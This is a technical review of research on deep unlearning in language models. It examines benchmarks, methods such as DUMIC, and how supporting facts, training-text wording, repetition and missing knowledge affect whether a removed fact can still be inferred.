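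| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

A version from November 2025 renames the dataset Eval-DU and adds real facts from MQuAKE, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri extended the dataset again to study the wording of training text.

The best result, 0.77, means the model lost about 23% of its other facts, or roughly 160 of 700, in an attempt to unlearn just one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage. The models and facts were the same in both cases, so the extra damage comes from the stricter standard for success.

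These methods had little chance of meeting that standard efficiently. They trained only on the target and had no information about the rules or the supporting facts, so they could break supporting paths only as a side effect. The results show that unlearning only the target doesn't reliably remove what supports it. A developer who knew which facts supported the target could add some of them to the forget set, and the results don't show how well the same methods would work then.

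The side effects also fell more heavily on family relationships than on biographical facts. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, they retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the family relationships resemble the targets, which are also family facts. Resemblance is a poor guide to what a method should remove, because most facts about other people's aunts and brothers have no bearing on whether Wyatt is Camila's child.

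Who's Harry Potter did badly because it changes a word's probability only if the extra training on the target made that word more likely. Other words keep their original probabilities however high the strength setting is, so the model keeps many of the supporting facts. Wu and colleagues raised the setting to 100 million, but recall stayed low.

The other three methods generally did better on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are related, which might help related facts disappear together. But the researchers also used twice the learning rate for the two smaller models as for the larger ones, so each training step may have done more damage. With only four models, it's hard to tell these explanations apart.

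These averages combine targets that have small minimal sets with targets that require more than ten deletions, so they can't show whether targets with more support are harder to unlearn.

### Choosing which facts to cut

A newer method, DUMIC, identifies the supporting facts before unlearning begins. *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, the September 2026 paper that introduced it, gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten they are siblings may still know that Arthur and Molly Weasley are their parents.

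DUMIC first searches for supporting paths by querying the model about Ron, then about the people and things in its answers, and so on until it reaches Ginny. It also uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to read likely names from the model's internal activity, in case the model has associations that don't appear in its answers. Next, DUMIC uses another language model to check whether the facts on each path support the target, and discards paths containing facts that the first model doesn't seem to have learned. Finally, it chooses a cut and adds those facts to the forget set, which it passes to an ordinary unlearning method.

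DUMIC treats each fact as a link between two entities. One path from Ron to Ginny runs through Arthur and another through Molly, so the cut must include at least one link from each. Each link is weighted by the model's confidence in that fact, as measured by its answer to a multiple-choice question. DUMIC selects the cut with the lowest total weight, so it tends to delete facts in which the model has less confidence. Wei and colleagues had already used graphs with confidence scores to evaluate unlearning.

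Finding the cut with the lowest total weight in a graph is much easier than finding a smallest set of deletions under arbitrary rules. But treating the problem as a graph can lead to unnecessary deletions, because a cut must break every route between Ron and Ginny, including any that join parts of different paths and don't imply that they are siblings. Weighting facts by confidence is also a crude way to measure their value. "Arthur is Ron's father" helps someone deduce a lot about the other Weasleys, but it gets no more weight than an equally certain fact that supports nothing else.

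The researchers tested DUMIC on two 2026 models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They built a reference graph of 1,862 entities and 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books, then kept only the facts each model seemed to know. The targets were the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, averaging about 32 paths each for Qwen and 28 for Gemma.

Without using the reference graph, DUMIC found 2,618 supporting paths for Qwen and 1,376 for Gemma, covering 96 and 93 of the 100 targets. It found no paths to cut for the remaining 4 and 7. Without the names from the model's internal activity, it would have found 2,218 paths for Qwen and 828 for Gemma.

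The researchers compared three forget sets. The first contained only the 100 targets. The second added the facts in the minimum cuts, for a total of 236 facts on Qwen and 232 on Gemma. The third contained the targets and every supporting fact found, or 616 facts on Qwen and 639 on Gemma.

The cuts were surprisingly small. On Qwen, removing 136 additional facts was enough to break all 2,618 paths the search had found. Many paths must therefore have shared facts or run through facts that were themselves targets.

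The forgetting score measures damage to the supporting paths in the reference graph, not to the target itself. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model answers wrongly or says "unknown" when asked about any of the path's facts. Otherwise, it scores the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The researchers averaged the scores over each target's paths, then over all the targets. To measure damage to other knowledge, they checked how often the model gave the same answers as before about nearby facts that didn't support the target. They also gave it a general reasoning test, on which Qwen scored 0.900 and Gemma 0.814 before unlearning.

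The table gives results for two of the five unlearning methods they tried. The second is a version of NPO that also trains the model on facts it should retain.

| Model and method | Forget set | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
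| Qwen, NPO with retained facts | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma, NPO with retained facts | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
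| | All supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |

Unlearning the minimum cut broke or weakened more supporting paths than unlearning the targets alone, with all five methods and on both models. Unlearning every supporting fact usually broke or weakened even more, but it sometimes badly damaged the model. After gradient ascent on all the supporting facts, Gemma changed every one of its answers about nearby facts and scored zero on reasoning. Its perfect forgetting score is meaningless, because a model that gets everything wrong also breaks every path. With gradient difference on Gemma, unlearning all the supporting facts was less effective than unlearning the minimum cut, with a forgetting score of only 0.208 compared with 0.491, and it also reduced the reasoning score to 0.106.

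Gradient ascent on the targets alone scored 0.799 on Qwen, even though that forget set wasn't designed to break any supporting paths. Some targets probably support other targets, and changes to a model's weights can also spill over to related facts. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The score for the targets alone fell to 0.109, while the minimum cut still scored 0.789. This suggests that spillover accounted for much of the 0.799, although LoRA may also have removed the targets less thoroughly.

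Part of DUMIC's advantage comes from having more training examples. The researchers enlarged Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, matching the size of the set with the minimum cut. With gradient ascent, the forgetting score was 0.799 for the original targets, 0.871 for the enlarged set and 0.926 for DUMIC. Across the five methods, the extra examples accounted for about a third to three-quarters of DUMIC's original gain. DUMIC still scored higher on forgetting with every method, by 0.033 to 0.167, but it also changed more answers about nearby facts. Choosing the right facts seems to help, though by less than the main comparison suggests.

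Like recall, the forgetting score has the weakness of rewarding partial success. With about 32 paths per target, a score of 0.926 could mean that roughly two paths to each target survive, and one is enough to deduce it. Deep unlearning requires that a target lose every path, but the researchers don't report how many targets did.

### More targets, but fewer paths to each

The 100 targets came from the most densely supported part of the graph, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary facts. A fact with only one or two supporting paths might be easier to unlearn deeply, or a cut might affect it less. The experiment included no sparsely supported targets for comparison.

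The researchers varied the number of targets on Qwen, using the 50, 100 and 200 facts with the most supporting paths. DUMIC's forgetting score, averaged over the five methods, fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Between 50 and 200 targets, it fell from 0.992 to 0.841 with gradient ascent and from 0.996 to 0.485 with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

The researchers ranked targets by their number of paths, so each larger group added facts with no more support than those already in it. As the number of targets quadrupled, their average support fell and unlearning succeeded less often. Either change could have made unlearning less successful, so the result doesn't show that dense support makes facts easier to unlearn.

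Several explanations are plausible. Removing 200 facts and their supports may be harder than removing 50. The researchers suggest that DUMIC's search may have found a smaller share of the paths to the additional targets, leaving more of those paths uncut. The additional targets may also have shared fewer supporting facts with the others, so each deletion helped remove fewer targets.

The decline is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which having more separate paths reduces the chance of breaking them all. DUMIC's score averages the damage per path, so it doesn't necessarily rise or fall with the number of paths. To isolate the effect of density, the researchers could compare 50 targets that have many supporting paths with 50 that have few, and count how many in each group lose every path.

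## Does it matter how facts are connected in the training text?

The same facts can appear in training text as separate sentences or together in a biography, and they can appear once or many times. These choices don't change which facts follow from which, but they can change how well unlearning works. If the texts for a dense world and a sparse world differ in these ways, a difference in test results may come from the text rather than the density.

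### The same facts in different text

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri kept the facts fixed and changed only how the training text expressed them. They extended EDU-RELAT into Eval-DU+, which has 862 facts, and TOFU into TOFU+, which has the same 4,000 facts as TOFU. They used GPT-4o to write extra wordings of every fact, and passages that each combine all the facts about one person.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B on different versions of the text, then tried to unlearn 100 randomly chosen facts from Eval-DU+ or 40 from TOFU+. They used gradient ascent and the task vector method, and gave each method either one or three new wordings of every target fact.

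Their trade-off score compares how fast a model loses the facts it should forget with how fast it loses the rest. At each strength of unlearning, they measured the average probability that the model completes a fact correctly, separately for the forget and retain sets. They divided each average by its value before unlearning, plotted the retain score against the forget score, and took the area under the curve. A perfect method scores 1. If the retain score falls steadily to half by the time the forget score reaches zero, the area is 0.75. If both scores fall at the same rate, the area is 0.5, and the method isn't selective.

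Scores in the table are averages over the two methods and the two numbers of wordings. The last row uses the same training text as the row for ordinary passages, but its forget set is instead every fact about ten people in Eval-DU+ or two authors in TOFU+.

| Training text | Llama 2, Eval-DU+ | Gemma 2, Eval-DU+ | Qwen3, Eval-DU+ | Llama 2, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of every fact | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
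| Three wordings of the facts to forget, one of the rest | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| One wording of the facts to forget, three of the rest | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary passages about one person each, in three versions | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Passages with a separate sentence for each fact, in three versions | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 | not tested |
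| Ordinary passages, forgetting everything about some people | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Extra wordings made facts harder to remove and easier to keep. When every fact had three wordings, the gain in keeping facts slightly outweighed the loss in removing them, and scores rose by 0.01 to 0.05. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way, which makes them easier to target. But every model made the same number of passes through its text, so a fact with three wordings also got three times as much training. Repeating a single wording three times would have shown how much the variety itself matters. The scores also have no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

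Combining facts in a passage had a much larger effect. Ordinary passages lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.17 compared with separate statements of the same facts, also in three wordings. On Gemma 2, the average fell below 0.5, so the model lost the targets slightly more slowly than the facts it should have kept. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri think a model trained on whole biographies may store everything about a person together under that person's name, which makes it hard to remove one fact alone.

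Giving each fact its own sentence within the passage recovered most of this loss on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but only about a quarter of it on Qwen3. The new sentences also repeat people's names where the ordinary passages often use pronouns, and they look more like the single-fact sentences that the researchers used for unlearning and testing. Either difference could explain part of the improvement.

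Forgetting everything about a person was also easier than forgetting scattered facts, by 0.03 to 0.08. This advantage nearly disappeared in the retain score measured when the average probability for forgotten facts had dropped to 0.1. For Llama 2 on Eval-DU+, that score averaged about 0.13 for both forget sets, compared with 0.21 for passages with separate sentences.

These scores count only the target facts, so they don't measure deep unlearning. A method can score well even if the retained facts about a person's relatives still imply the facts it removed. But the scores do show that text alone can change a benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark built from encyclopedia articles could look harder than one built from separate statements even if its facts had no more logical connections.

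### More contracts for each company

Adding connections to a test world usually adds text too. Qiu and colleagues gave fictitious companies contracts with random terms and compared two contracts in a set of 20. Company A had signed eight contracts and company B seven, one of them with A. Company C had signed only one, also with A. The researchers measured how connected a contract is by adding the two companies' totals and subtracting one, so that the shared contract counts once. The contract between A and B scores 8 + 7 − 1 = 14, and the one between A and C scores 8 + 1 − 1 = 8.

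They then unlearned each contract and calculated

deviation score = 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

where F is the share of the words in the correct answers that the model still gives for the forgotten contract, and R is the same share for the retained contracts. Lower is better. With gradient difference on Llama 2, the better-connected contract scored 65.6 and the other 29.4. The model kept over 90% of the retained answers both times, so nearly all of the gap came from failing to forget. The better-connected contract scored worse in 14 of 15 combinations of model and method. The exception was Mistral 7B with a KL penalty, an addition to gradient ascent that discourages changes to the model's other answers.

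The groups of ten companies with 9, 21 and 45 contracts gave a similar but less uniform result. The table shows deviation scores for gradient ascent and for DPO, which here trains the model to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten contract.

| Model and method | 9 contracts | 21 contracts | 45 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, gradient ascent | 43.0 | 46.9 | 57.6 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 27.5 | 38.1 | 40.5 |
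| Gemma, gradient ascent | 30.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 22.1 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| Mistral, DPO | 3.8 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemma, DPO | 17.1 | 15.7 | 16.9 |

Adding contracts made gradient ascent less successful on all three models but hardly affected DPO. It also made NPO less successful on Mistral and Gemma. On Llama 2, the NPO results for 9 and 45 contracts are identical, including the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake.

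Since the terms are random, logical density probably can't explain the trend. Each target contract shares a company with 16 other contracts in the group of 45, but with at most two in the group of 9. In the larger group, the target's company names therefore appear far more often in training, in questions with the same wording but different answers. If a company has the same address in all its contracts, the retained contracts still contain that answer, so a model retrained without the target would learn it too.

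Unlearning can damage a model's knowledge of facts that have no connection to the forgotten ones. Qiu and colleagues unlearned a sales contract, then tested the model on two other contracts whose parties had no links to it. With gradient ascent on Llama 2, the model kept 77% of its answers about the unrelated sales contract and 96% about the unrelated employment contract. When they unlearned an employment contract instead, the model kept 95% of its answers about the unrelated sales contract and 74% about the unrelated employment contract. Most other combinations of method and model showed the same pattern, so resemblance to the forgotten contract was enough to cause damage.

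Qiu and colleagues also tried to extend the result to pretraining facts. They replaced one company's name and address in the group of 45 contracts with those of Goldman Sachs or William Shakespeare, and found that the Goldman Sachs contracts were usually harder to unlearn than the Shakespeare ones. They attribute this to Goldman Sachs having more connections in the pretraining text, which they infer from it getting about 1.5 times as many web search results. But the models were still unlearning invented contracts, and two names are too few to separate the effect of connections from the effects of other differences between them.

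### Repeated facts are harder to remove

Repetition alone can make a fact harder to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) showed this by training four small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. They repeated one group of biographies ten times as often as the others, stating the same facts in varying sentence templates. The models were also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught them to answer questions about the rest with roughly 80% accuracy.

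Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn answers about either the frequent or the infrequent group. With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups, so unlearning seemed equally successful. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography to complete with the employer's name, its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group. Larger models stopped answering the questions but retained even more of the biographies.

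Training the models to say "I don't know" hid the facts without removing them. The models could still complete at least 98% of the biographies correctly, whether the people were in the frequent or the infrequent group.

The extra copies added no new facts about anyone, so they added no supporting paths. This matters when comparing worlds of different logical density, because a dense world often has more derived facts, and training text that states them all will mention the same people more often. A fact might then be harder to unlearn because its subject appears many times in the training text, and not because other facts imply it. Repetition may also explain why Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found facts with three wordings harder to remove.

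Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text is public. They collected real facts about capital cities, authors and other subjects, then counted how often the two names in each fact appeared within 200 tokens (words or parts of words) of each other in that text. They compared 100 facts from the most frequent third with 100 from the least frequent third. The typical count was at least 100 times higher in the frequent group.

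The model forgot the infrequent facts more thoroughly than the frequent ones, for a similar amount of damage to its other abilities. Even when it stopped answering questions about the frequent facts, it kept at least 99% of its original score for judging whether they were true. So the effect is not limited to small models and invented biographies.

These real facts isolate the effect of repetition less well, though. Text that mentions France and Paris together may not mention capitals. It may also include the Élysée Palace or the French parliament, which would help a reader infer the capital. In ordinary text, frequent facts probably tend to have more support, so the OLMo results could reflect repetition, support or both.

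### Questions that mix what to forget and what to keep

Most benchmarks test forgotten and retained facts in separate questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that properties many benchmarks share can make progress look better than it is. In one test, they gave ordinary MMLU exam questions to a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, but replaced one wrong answer in each question with a term common in the forgotten material. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the right answers stayed the same.

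Several of the same researchers built a larger benchmark around this idea, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which replaced wrong answers with terms from a longer list. One algebra question, for example, gained the option "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% for RMU, the method that disrupts a model's internal activity on forgotten topics. It changed by less than two percentage points for gradient ascent, NPO and their variants. On questions for models that had unlearned TOFU, accuracy rose by about five points, perhaps because the odd terms were easier to rule out.

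Hu and colleagues also combined a question about forgotten material with one about retained material in the same prompt. For example, they asked models that had unlearned Harry Potter what Harry sees in a magic mirror and what a kingdom in another series, *His Dark Materials*, is called. The models should still be able to answer the second question. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the retained question also appeared in the unlearned model's reply.

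Adding the forgotten question usually lowered this score a lot. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, it fell from 0.30 to 0.15 on Harry Potter, from 0.29 to 0.08 on hazardous knowledge, from 0.26 to 0.09 on facts about famous people, and from 0.59 to 0.38 on TOFU. A developer who asked the questions only separately would overestimate how useful the model remained for people who ask about both topics together.

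Unlearning may not have caused the whole drop. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's scores on the joined questions, and that model might also give shorter or differently worded answers to two questions at once. In one example, the original model explained Euler's theorem differently when the prompt also contained a question about a virus. Its first explanation, which served as the reference, described Fermat's little theorem, a special case of Euler's, so the unlearned model could lose marks for giving a more accurate answer.

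Joined questions are easy to separate, so the right behaviour is clear. Other questions depend on both kinds of knowledge. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Elder Wand and the One Ring reflect the corrupting influence of power. Another language model rated the replies of models that had unlearned only Harry Potter, and more than 80% scored below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. It's hard to say what a good answer would be, since a model that has never heard of the Elder Wand can't make the comparison. A question about Botox as a migraine treatment has a similar problem if the model is supposed to forget botulinum toxin as a weapon.

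In a further test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text to see whether the forgotten answers would return. In models that had unlearned Harry Potter through gradient ascent, overlap with the original answers rose from 0.29 to 0.49 after training on text about Harry, to 0.35 after text about magic, and hardly at all after meaningless Latin filler. But in models that had unlearned famous people through NPO, text about car brands raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.26, slightly more than text about films and celebrities did. Related text therefore helped in some cases but wasn't always necessary.

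All these tests change the questions or fine-tune the model after unlearning, but the facts in the test world and the supporting paths between them stay the same. A large drop in the score therefore isn't evidence that dense facts are harder to unlearn.

### Harry Potter and the US senators

Shah and colleagues asked whether the better-connected parts of a subject are more likely to survive unlearning. They made four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, unlearn either Harry Potter or US senators from 2000 to 2010. They used the Who's Harry Potter method, which trains a model to give generic answers instead of the original ones, and gradient ascent with a KL penalty. For each subject, they wrote 300 prompts in four styles: plain, emotional, logical, and authority-based.

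They gave each prompt an entanglement score based on their graphs of which characters or senators appear together:

entanglement = sum over the names in the prompt of (times mentioned × 0.85^distance)

Distance is the number of links from a name to the nearest of a few central characters or senators. Mentioning a central character adds 1 to a prompt's score and mentioning a direct neighbour adds 0.85, so a prompt that mentions one of each scores 1.85. Mentioning a second central character raises the score to 2.85.

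Before unlearning, models recalled more facts when prompts had higher scores, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with Who's Harry Potter, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent, they turned negative for both subjects and all four models, at −0.14 to −0.25. But even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

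Shah and colleagues propose that many connections give a model more routes to a fact. On this account, the Who's Harry Potter method hides the answer but leaves the routes intact, so well-connected facts still leak most. Gradient ascent instead damages the weights that store the forgotten facts. A well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so updates aimed at those facts damage it too, and it degrades more than an isolated fact.

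This would explain why the sign changed. Weakening every answer equally should only have moved the correlation towards zero. A difference in overall strength between the two methods can't easily explain the change either, because they left similar average recall on Harry Potter (14.8% and 13.1%) but their correlations had opposite signs.

Other results from the same experiment are harder to fit with this account. Prompts that appeal to authority had the highest average entanglement scores, so after gradient ascent they should have produced less recall than plain prompts. Instead, they produced 5 to 17 percentage points more recall, for both subjects and all four models. The negative correlations come from comparing prompts within the same style, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the comparison is within a style or across styles.

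To test for causation, Shah and colleagues added names to 100 low-scoring prompts and removed names from 100 high-scoring prompts for each subject. The table shows recall before and after the changes.

| Change to the prompt | Who's Harry Potter | Gradient ascent with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Names added to low-scoring prompts | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Names removed from high-scoring prompts | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

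All four changes went in the predicted direction. But the results for the unedited prompts contradict the negative correlation, which would mean lower recall for high-scoring prompts. After gradient ascent, recall was 0.37 for the high-scoring prompts and only 0.13 for the low-scoring ones.

Rewriting a prompt changes the model's cues but not its knowledge. A richer prompt might help a model recover answers that it has only learned to suppress. After gradient ascent, the same prompt might cause more disruption because it contains more of the names that the method trained against. Both effects could occur even if well-connected facts shared no more weights than isolated ones. To show that a fact's connections cause it to survive unlearning, researchers would need to change those connections in the training data and keep the prompt the same.

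Rewriting the prompts also changed their content. In one original, Ted Kennedy voted against "the bill". The new version names the 2003 Medicare act and adds that three other senators joined him, including Paul Wellstone, who died in 2002. In the printed instructions, the judge models are given the response but not the prompt or the correct answer, and must report what percentage is "objectively verifiable". A model could therefore score well for recall by repeating true details from a longer prompt.

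The two subjects aren't useful for comparing densities either, because their graphs are almost equally dense by the ordinary formula. The subjects also differ in other ways, since one comes from seven novels and the other from Wikipedia articles about real people.

Both graphs record only which names appear together, so a high entanglement score doesn't mean a fact has many supporting paths. The correlations may help predict which prompts will leak, but they don't show whether facts that follow from others are harder to unlearn.

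## How do missing facts and uncertain beliefs change the result?

A tester can look for supporting paths only among listed facts, and lists of real facts are incomplete. A missing fact hides every path that runs through it, so a real knowledge base looks less dense than the world it describes. The model may still have learned the missing fact from its training text, and someone could use that fact to deduce the target.

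In the small family, this can produce a false success. Suppose a model stores three facts: Camila's husband is Xavier, Wyatt's father is Xavier, and Wyatt's mother is Camila. The tester's list omits the third. An unlearning method removes the target, (Camila, child, Wyatt), and the marriage. The tester finds no remaining path to the target and reports deep unlearning, with a recall of 1. But anyone who asks the model who Wyatt's mother is can work out the target from the answer.

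A list with missing facts omits a larger share of paths than of facts. If a list includes each fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it includes a two-fact path with probability 0.64 and a three-fact path with probability 0.51. A list that omits a fifth of the facts therefore omits about half of the three-fact paths. If a target has ten separate two-fact paths, the tester has only about a 1% chance of seeing them all.

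### Right answers that nobody listed

Researchers who build systems to fill gaps in knowledge graphs face a similar problem. They usually test a system by hiding some known facts and checking how highly it ranks them among all possible answers. Under the closed-world assumption, every unlisted answer counts as wrong.

Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, showed how missing facts can make a score misleading. They asked a system which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The two test answers, swimming and sailing, both ranked fifth. The usual score is the average of 1 divided by each test answer's rank, so the system got 0.20. But the four sports ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also in the Games and were missing from the test answers. When the researchers added these and two other missing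 sports, the score rose to 0.82.

They also derived an approximate formula for the expected score:

expected score ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1))

Here ℓ is the share of correct answers that the system recognises, β is the share missing from the list, and N is the number of correct answers to find. If there are 43 correct answers and 35% are missing, a system that recognises 70% of them should score about 0.19. A perfect system should score only about 0.22, although it would score 1 with a complete list. Because these scores are so close, random variation can easily put two systems in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues calculated that a tester would need at least 1,140 questions to keep the risk of a wrong order below 5% when the systems recognise 70% and 75% of the answers. If the second system recognised 71%, the tester would need 28,500.

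To check the theory, researchers generated a family tree with 192,532 facts and a complete list of what was true. After they removed some facts at random, some stronger systems scored lower than weaker ones. They warn that gaps may do more harm when a question has several conditions, because one missing fact can remove a correct answer from the list.

The closed-world assumption makes a system look worse than it is in these tests, but it makes an unlearning method look better than it is, because the tester overlooks knowledge the model still has. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) instead treats unlisted predictions as unknown until someone labels them. To limit the cost, it collects labels only for predictions with a confidence of at least 0.80. An unlearning test with the same cut-off would miss the model's weaker beliefs, which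 can matter a lot when there are many of them.

### Many weak paths can replace a strong one

Suppose a path to the target has three facts, each independently correct with probability 0.9. The path holds only if all three are correct, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 0.73. If three such paths share no facts, the probability that at least one holds is 1 − (1 − 0.73)³, or 0.98. With a probability of 0.6 per fact, the figures are 0.22 for one path and 0.52 for three.

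| Probability of each fact | One path | Three separate paths | Three paths with one shared fact | Ten separate paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

Missing facts and uncertain beliefs make each path less reliable, but a denser world compensates by providing more paths. If each fact is 0.6 reliable, six separate paths together are more reliable than a single path whose facts are each 0.9 reliable. Paths that share a fact help less, because together they can never be more reliable than the shared fact.

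This matters for unlearning methods that make a model less sure of facts without removing them. If such a method lowers the probability of every fact from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability of a target with one path falls from 0.73 to 0.22, while the probability of a target with ten separate paths falls only from nearly 1 to 0.91.

Some tests instead rate a path by its weakest fact, as DUMIC's forgetting score does. This gives 0.9 or 0.6 in the example, however long the path is. The rule is correct if the other facts are always right whenever the weakest one is. Otherwise it overstates the path's reliability. If we don't assume the facts are independent, we know only that a path of three facts at 0.9 holds with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.6, the range is 0 to 0.6.

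The weakest-fact rule can also understate the effect of density. Suppose a target has ten paths of three facts each, and the model holds each fact with probability 0.6. A tester who rates the target by its best path still gives it 0.6, but if the facts are independent, the probability that at least one path holds is 0.91. Independence is a strong assumption. A model that confuses Xavier with someone else may be wrong about every fact that involves him, so extra paths through Xavier would add little.

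### What a model half-knows

Wei and colleagues measured how much uncertain knowledge still supports a target after unlearning. They used YAGO3-10, a graph of more than a million facts drawn mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and collected the supporting facts for each target in four steps:

1. Start with the target's subject and find every entity within three links of it in YAGO3-10.
2. For each of these entities, ask the model whether each possible relation to the subject holds, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options.
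3. Keep the facts to which the model answers "yes" with enough confidence.
4. Repeat from the newly found entities, then keep only the facts on paths of up to three steps that reach the target's object.

They measured confidence by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the probabilities of the three answers. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain. The main tests allowed an entropy of up to 1, which can admit a "yes" with a probability of only 0.5. The researchers first adjusted the probabilities to match how often the models' answers were right. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.475 to 0.031.

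This search can find some facts missing from YAGO3-10, since it queries every type of relation between nearby entities. But it can't find a path through an entity missing from the graph, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the models may hold such knowledge.

OpenAI's o4-mini then scored how easily someone could infer the target from the collected facts, from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the inference was reasonable. Its instructions were to treat the facts as true and use no outside knowledge. They didn't specify the product rule or the weakest-fact rule, but they allowed extra paths to make up for low confidence. For example, an uncertain direct statement of the target could still earn a 5 if several other paths supported it.

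To check the judge, three PhD students rated 50 targets under the same instructions. Their average ratings correlated strongly with the judge's, but there were some disagreements. In one case, the human rating was 0 even though the target was among the 47 facts listed. In another, the target was the fact that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina, which the judge rated 1 and the human rating was 4. The higher rating relied on a chain in which Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, which is in Pineville, which is in Iredell County. Pineville is actually a town in Mecklenburg County. The rater had followed the instructions, but the supporting chain reached a true conclusion through a series of mistakes.

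Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 200 targets for each model. They ran each method with and without LoRA and wrote the targets as either sentences or questions, which made 40 combinations across the two models. Their effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in the judge's rating, so 1 means the target can no longer be inferred at all. They calculated it first from the model's confidence in the target alone, then with the supporting facts included. The table gives five examples. SCRUB trains a model to differ from the original model on the facts to forget and to match it on the others.

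| Model and method | Form of targets | Score, target alone | Score with supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCRUB | Questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |
| Llama, SCRUB with LoRA | Sentences | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.997 |
| Llama, NPO with LoRA | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | Sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |
| Qwen, NPO with LoRA | Sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.943 |

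The score was lower with supporting facts in all 40 combinations, so tests of the target alone overstated success. The average difference was about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is complete success. Wei and colleagues emphasise the proportional drop, which exceeded 30% in more than half of the combinations. These percentages often make the overstatement look larger than it was, and some come from methods that hardly worked. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% drop.

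Unlearning also looked more successful when the researchers raised the confidence a fact needed to count as support. This fits the calculation above, in which many doubtful facts can add up to strong support. The experiment didn't compare targets with many paths to targets with few, so it can't show how much density made up for the uncertainty.

### Questions that run through the forgotten fact

Another way to look for remaining knowledge is to ask questions that take several steps to answer, as *GONE* does with facts from Wikidata. If the target fact is who directed a film, a two-step question might be which country the film's director is a citizen of. The benchmark also includes reversed questions, such as which film a given person directed.

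The table shows how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. NEDS, introduced with *GONE*, combines NPO with training on ten facts closely related to the target, so that the model keeps those facts.

| Model and method | Direct questions | Reversed questions | Multi-step questions | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.728 |
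| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.365 | 0.791 | 0.594 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.698 |
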